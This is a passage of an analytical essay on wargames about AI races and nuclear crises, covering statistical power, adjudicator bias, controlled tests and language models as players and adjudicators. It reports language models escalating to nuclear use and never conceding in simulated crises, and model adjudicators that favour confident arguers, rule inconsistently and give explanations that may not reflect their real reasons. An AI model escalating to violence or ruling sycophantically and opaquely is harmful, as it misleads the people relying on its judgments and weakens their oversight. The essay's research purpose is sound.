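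If Claude always plays Anthropic, nobody can tell whether a result comes from the model or from the company's starting position. The designers found that Claude consistently improved its score the most, and either could be the cause. Rotating the four models through the four companies would separate the two causes and also show whether a model treats its own developer differently.

### Nuclear crises between language models

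The most detailed games between language models are about nuclear war and don't include an AI race. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, over 329 turns in total. In each game, two players led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

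In every turn, each side assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Once a crisis reached the nuclear level, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would make an action more extreme than intended.

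At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic attack, the kind aimed at an enemy's cities, in 76%. Full strategic war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's nuclear actions to that level. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground. In *Shall we play a game?*, a summary for general readers, Payne (2026) notes that the models showed little horror at this, although they had been reminded how devastating nuclear war would be.

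Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. A runner-up in the endgame of Intelligence Rising faces similar pressure, since it has one last chance to avoid defeat. But Payne acknowledges that higher stakes may explain part of the change, since the deadline scenarios also included a feared first strike and a threat to overthrow the government.

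The rules rewarded escalation. Whichever side took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Threats of a strategic attack counted for less until one side had used a tactical weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. The briefings also encouraged escalation. In one, the models read that backing down would look weak, and in another that whoever struck first would probably survive. A model that made concessions would usually have lost territory, so it isn't very surprising that none did.

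Human players seem more reluctant than language models to use nuclear weapons. In the cyber and nuclear crisis games described earlier, none of the 115 groups used them in the first scenario, and 9 of 97 did in the second. But those games had different rules from Payne's. For a fair comparison, people would have to play Payne's game with the same briefings and scoring.

### Where does the escalation come from?

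League and Dawson expected the same thing when they ran a game about a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with AI players. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided even the demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

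They suggest that the goals of the game cause the escalation. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had blamed the text on which models train, which they consider full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy and short of examples of de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list. Together, the two studies cover three of four possible combinations:

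| | Moves from a list | Moves in the players' own words |
|---|---|---|
| The game sets the goal | Payne | League and Dawson's third version |
| Players set their own goals | Neither study | League and Dawson's first two versions |

Running all four versions with the same models and the same crisis would show whether the goal or the list matters more. Both explanations could be right, if a competitive goal leads a model to draw on the coercive strategies in its training text. Human groups should also play the version with Red's goal, because if they use nuclear weapons too, the problem lies at least partly in the game. The same question applies to AI race games, because Intelligence Rising also tells its players how to win.

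### What cheap repetition gains and loses

Language models make it possible to run enough games to detect small effects. Suppose a new rule raises the share of games with a treaty from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a standard test, a researcher needs nearly 400 games with the rule and as many without it. Intelligence Rising's facilitators would need about 70 years to run both sets at their recorded pace. Researchers can also restart a game between models from the same turn with one fact changed, whereas human players would remember what happened the first time.

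But a thousand games by one model aren't like a thousand games by different people. Suppose 30% of the variation between games comes from which model is playing, and the rest from chance within each game. For estimating what players in general would do, the games are then worth the following number of fully independent ones:

| Games played | All by one model | Spread evenly over five models |
|---|---|---|
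| 10 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 14.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 16.5 |

After the first hundred games, playing more with the same model barely improves the estimate. Using more models helps, though by less than the table shows if the models were trained on much of the same text. Even a perfect estimate of how models play may not match how people play.

Running a game many times is much more useful for comparing two rules with the same model, because the model's habits affect both versions. Those habits can still distort the comparison. If a model never makes concessions, for example, more runs won't show whether a rule encourages them.

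The wording of the instructions can also affect play as much as the rules do, so each version of the game needs to be run with several wordings. A game played only by models doesn't teach officials or students anything, and teaching them was the main purpose of Intelligence Rising.

A facilitator with limited time can use models to decide which games are worth playing with people. Several models could each play a few hundred games under the current rules and a few hundred with a proposed change. If the change makes a large difference for every model, a dozen human games with each version might be enough to show whether people respond the same way. If the effect differs between models, the facilitator should look at how each one played before recruiting people.

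## Testing what the results show

"Races end in war" is a natural conclusion to draw from these games. It can mean at least four things, each of which needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does the Intelligence Rising record provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| A race can lead to war in a particular way | One believable game | Yes |
| Races in this game usually end in war | A count of games | No, only phrases such as "quite a few" |
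| Racing causes war in this game | Comparable games with and without a race | No |
| Racing would cause war between real states | All of the above, plus evidence from outside the games | No |

The third claim is hard to test because most games include some kind of race. Suppose 40 of the 43 games had one, and each game had a 30% chance of war for reasons unrelated to racing. There would then be about a one-in-three chance that all three games without a race stayed peaceful (0.7³ ≈ 34%). Anyone comparing them with the other 40 might wrongly conclude that racing caused the wars.

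### Did the rules produce the result?

A good way to check whether a game's rules explain a result is to list the game's main assumptions and ask what players would do if they cared only about winning. The rules are enough to explain what the facilitators observed if such players would have done the same. If the rules favored different behavior, something else must have influenced the players.

| Assumption | Findings it makes likely | A finding it doesn't explain |
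|---|---|---|
| Few actors, with one company per country | Two national blocs that attack each other | American companies often act behind their government's back |
| Fast progress | Governments fall behind, and talks start late | Some groups pause before RTAI |
| Play ends at RTAI | Nobody delays deployment, and most attacks come late | China sometimes seizes Taiwan's chip plants before the endgame |
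| Each team wins separately | Theft, deception and attacks | Almost every game has a team that champions safety |

All four assumptions make war more likely, so the wars in these games are weak evidence about the real world. The findings in the last column are better evidence about the players, though they can have other causes, such as who signed up to play.

The game has few actors, so it leaves out some important developers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that start-ups have led much of the innovation yet appear in the game only as outside shocks. They also find it hard to represent companies that release their models openly. Such releases could make war less likely, because a country that can download a model nearly as good as the leader's has less reason to attack.

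How much a finding should change someone's confidence in a claim depends on how likely the finding would be if the claim were false. Suppose a reader is 30% confident that real states would fight over RTAI. Suppose also that 60% of games end in war if states would fight, and 50% do even if they wouldn't, because the victory conditions encourage war. Seeing one game end in war should then raise the reader's confidence only to 34%. If all teams shared the victory and the two figures were 40% and 10%, one war should raise it from 30% to 63%.

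### Weaknesses in the record

The three people who compiled the record also designed the game, ruled on the players' actions and wrote the paper. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites the wargaming researcher Stephen Downes-Martin, who argues that an adjudicator is the dominant player in a game because they control the reality everyone else sees. On this view, those three people were the dominant players in all 43 games.

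Downes-Martin recommends analysing adjudicators' behaviour in the same way as any other player's. He also thinks the reasons for players' decisions are more worth recording than the decisions themselves. For the claim that "races end in war", it matters whether a team attacked because it feared domination or because its players wanted to win the game.

The facilitators regularly exchanged lessons, so their observations aren't independent. Once one noticed a pattern, the others may have started looking for it or ruling in ways that encouraged it. The facilitators are also similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. If a fifth of the variation between games came from who was facilitating, and each person ran about 14 games, the 43 games would provide only about as much information as 12 independent ones.

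Andrew Reddie, who studies wargames, lists further problems in slides for ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament and conflict research. He says data collection is often incidental and sponsors may influence the results. Money is probably a minor concern for Intelligence Rising, because the facilitators received a fixed rate and often waived it. The game's purpose could matter more, because a facilitator who wants players to take catastrophic risks seriously may find a dramatic ending more useful than a quiet one.

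An easy check would be to have people outside the project read the 17 completed forms and count the wars. If they found six, the total for all 43 games would be between 6 and 32, or 14% to 74%. That range is wide, but other people could check it.

The players were also self-selected, and people who choose to spend an afternoon on AI risk are probably more cautious than average. This helps explain the safety champions, but it also makes it more striking that nobody delayed deployment.

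Players had nothing real at stake, so they may have used force too readily. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by Emery that players escalate more in highly abstract, computer-assisted wargames because these hide the ethical and other non-material harms of conflict. Intelligence Rising reduces a country's armed forces to a single score. To test the hypothesis, a facilitator could ask teams to confirm every attack order in all games, and describe the likely casualties before each attack in half of them.

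The lack of stakes can also make players more generous. A company team that pays for safety research gives up no real revenue, so the games may overstate how much companies would spend on it.

### What the games' defenders can say

Players can try almost anything, so they can surprise the designers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that experts in international relations would expect many, but not all, of the recurring patterns. Running the games also made the facilitators much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI, which suggests that they learned something beyond what they had put into the rules.

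But people can also become convinced of a story by watching it dozens of times. Facilitators could help settle whether this has happened to them by writing down their predictions before each game and counting how many turned out wrong. Frequent mistakes would show that the games can surprise them.

Another defence of these games is that better data doesn't exist. Reddie told AFCEA, a defence and technology association, that there is no observational data to answer some important questions about international security. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, also see wargames as a way to study rare events. The lack of other data is a good reason to run games, but it doesn't make a weak result stronger.

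Researchers can also use archived wargames, as Lin-Greenberg and colleagues explain. For example, researchers could check whether players in older games attacked more often when a rival was about to gain a decisive weapon. The designers of those games weren't thinking about an AI race, so a similar pattern would be more independent evidence.

The AI Futures Project's exercise also offers some support, since it has produced wars too, despite its different rules and timescale. But both exercises centre on a fast race between the United States and China, and both come from a community that was already worried about such a race.

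*Frontier Autolab* (2026) describes a similar problem in simulations of companies run by language models. Four simulated firms reached related conclusions about the future economy, but three of them used the same model and had probably been exposed to the first firm's work. The paper therefore treats their agreement as a sign of the model's existing assumptions.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to develop and run their own games, including in other parts of the world. If designers in India or China built games without drawing on the existing ones and also found that races led to war, the agreement would be much stronger evidence.

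### What zero in 43 games means

No team in the record delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, but that doesn't mean the chance of a delay is zero. If each game independently has a probability *p* of a delay, the chance of seeing none in *n* games is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a standard upper bound on *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 43 games, the bound is about 7%. If delays were any more common than that, a record with none would be surprising.

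However, a game should count only if a team got as far as deciding whether to deploy. Some games ended earlier, for example because one side gained an overwhelming lead in cyber power. The facilitators don't say how many reached deployment, and the bound rises as that number falls:

| Independent games that count | Upper bound on the chance of a delay |
|---|---|
| 43 | 6.7% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
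| 12 | 22.1% |

The last row would also apply if all 43 games reached deployment but provided only as much evidence as 12 independent games. Counting every deploying team separately wouldn't solve the problem, because teams in the same game share a facilitator and influence each other.

Errors in the facilitators' memory matter less. If they had a 10% chance of forgetting any given delay, the bound for 43 games would rise only from 6.7% to 7.5%.

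The bound applies to similar players under the same rules. It isn't an estimate of how often real companies would wait, and it would be the same if the victory conditions were the only reason nobody waited.

### A controlled test

Wargames have a long history in nuclear strategy. Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues (2018) note in *Next-generation wargames* that people have since used them to study subjects as varied as elections and supply chains. In experimental wargaming, researchers try to identify causes better by running the same game many times, changing one thing and comparing the results.

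A good first test of the claim that "races end in war" would be to change the victory conditions. In half of the games, teams would win separately, as they do now. In the other half, every team would win if all deployed RTAI systems were safe. The starting scores, election results and number of rounds would be the same in every game.

The researchers should randomly assign each group a version after it has booked its session, so that nobody can give the peaceful version to the most cooperative group. They could also pair similar groups, such as two university courses, and give each a different version. Every facilitator should run both versions equally often.

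The facilitator doesn't need to know which version a group is playing. Players can read their victory conditions from sealed envelopes and keep them secret. After each game, the facilitator guesses the version. If facilitators guess correctly much more than half the time, the secrecy has failed and their expectations may have affected their rulings.

The researchers also have to define war before the first session. They could define it as one bloc using military force against the other's territory, forces or data centres before the safety check. Cyberattacks, blockades and threats would go into separate categories. Two people who don't know which version was played would then read the notes, with any mention of the victory conditions removed, and decide independently whether a war took place.

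The number of games needed depends mainly on the size of the effect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of games with a war under the two versions, and *p̄* is their average, a standard formula for the number of games per version is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 60% of games end in war under the current rules, the researchers need the following:

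| Share of games with a war under the new rule | Games per version |
|---|---|
| 20% | 23 |
| 30% | 42 |
| 40% | 97 |
| 50% | 388 |

Detecting a fall from 60% to 30% therefore takes 84 games in total. At the rate games have been recorded so far, that would take about seven and a half years. A conference with 60 participants and six facilitators could run six ten-person games at once. Starting each game just before the endgame would also save time, but researchers would learn nothing about how early choices lead to war.

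League and Dawson point out that even a well-funded project couldn't run enough human games to test every variable. Researchers should therefore first test the rules most likely to have produced the findings they care about.

If wars fell by half, the victory conditions would be a major cause of war in this game, but something else would have to explain the remaining wars. Finding no difference would be less clear. If 45% of games ended in war under both versions, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a substantial effect of the rule.

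### Letting a language model adjudicate

A language model could make 84 games cheaper to run and spare the facilitators hundreds of rulings. According to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, a few of the college's seminars used language models to speed up adjudication in the 2026 academic year, after games with strict rules had produced mixed results.

In *Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames. They see particular risks when players can propose anything and the adjudicator can rule freely, as in Intelligence Rising. A model may introduce bias, rule inconsistently or escalate the scenario inappropriately. The risks grow if models are also the players, because people then have less oversight.

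Several known weaknesses of language models could affect their rulings in an AI race game. A model that tends to agree with people may give too many dice to a team that argues confidently for its cyberattack. Its rulings may change if its instructions describe it as a "skeptical critic" instead of a "helpful assistant". In a long game, it may lose track of a treaty the teams signed three turns earlier. The reasons it gives for a ruling may also not be the real ones, so a log of its explanations isn't enough to check its work.

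Epstein measured how much rulings vary, using 378 actions from nine games about AI agents breaking into Hugging Face. The players followed a script, and each action came with a stated chance of success, which the adjudicator turned into a target for a 20-sided die. Epstein kept the original rolls and had models set the targets again, so any change in a result came from the adjudicator.

In one example, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and rolled a 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the player's arguments added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

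Epstein then had each model rule on the same actions again. The models contradicted themselves much less often when they started from the rulebook's number and adjusted it:

| Model | Results that changed when it adjusted the rulebook's number | Results that changed when it ruled freely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing one model with the other changed the results only about 3 percentage points more often than running the same model twice, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. Giving the model a starting number therefore seems more important than which model is used.

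The overall success rate can hide these changes. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. One of the exercise's published findings was based on only 15 rulings, and its frequency changed in every repeat run.

The players in Epstein's test couldn't react to a new ruling. In a live game, a single reversed result could decide whether a theft succeeds and a war follows. Suppose inconsistent rulings turn 10% of wars into peace and 10% of peaceful games into wars. If the true war rates in the two versions were 60% and 30%, they would appear as 58% and 34%, and the controlled test would need 67 games per version instead of 42.

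Epstein didn't measure which rulings were right, and consistent rulings can still be wrong. A model that always makes theft too easy, for example, would be consistent but produce too many thefts. Researchers should therefore give the model a written table of odds to start from, rerun its rulings, and ask experts to review the ones that the main findings depend on.

The same method would work for human facilitators. If the three who ran Intelligence Rising each ruled separately on the same recorded actions, with the same dice rolls, researchers could see how often a war depended on which facilitator was ruling.
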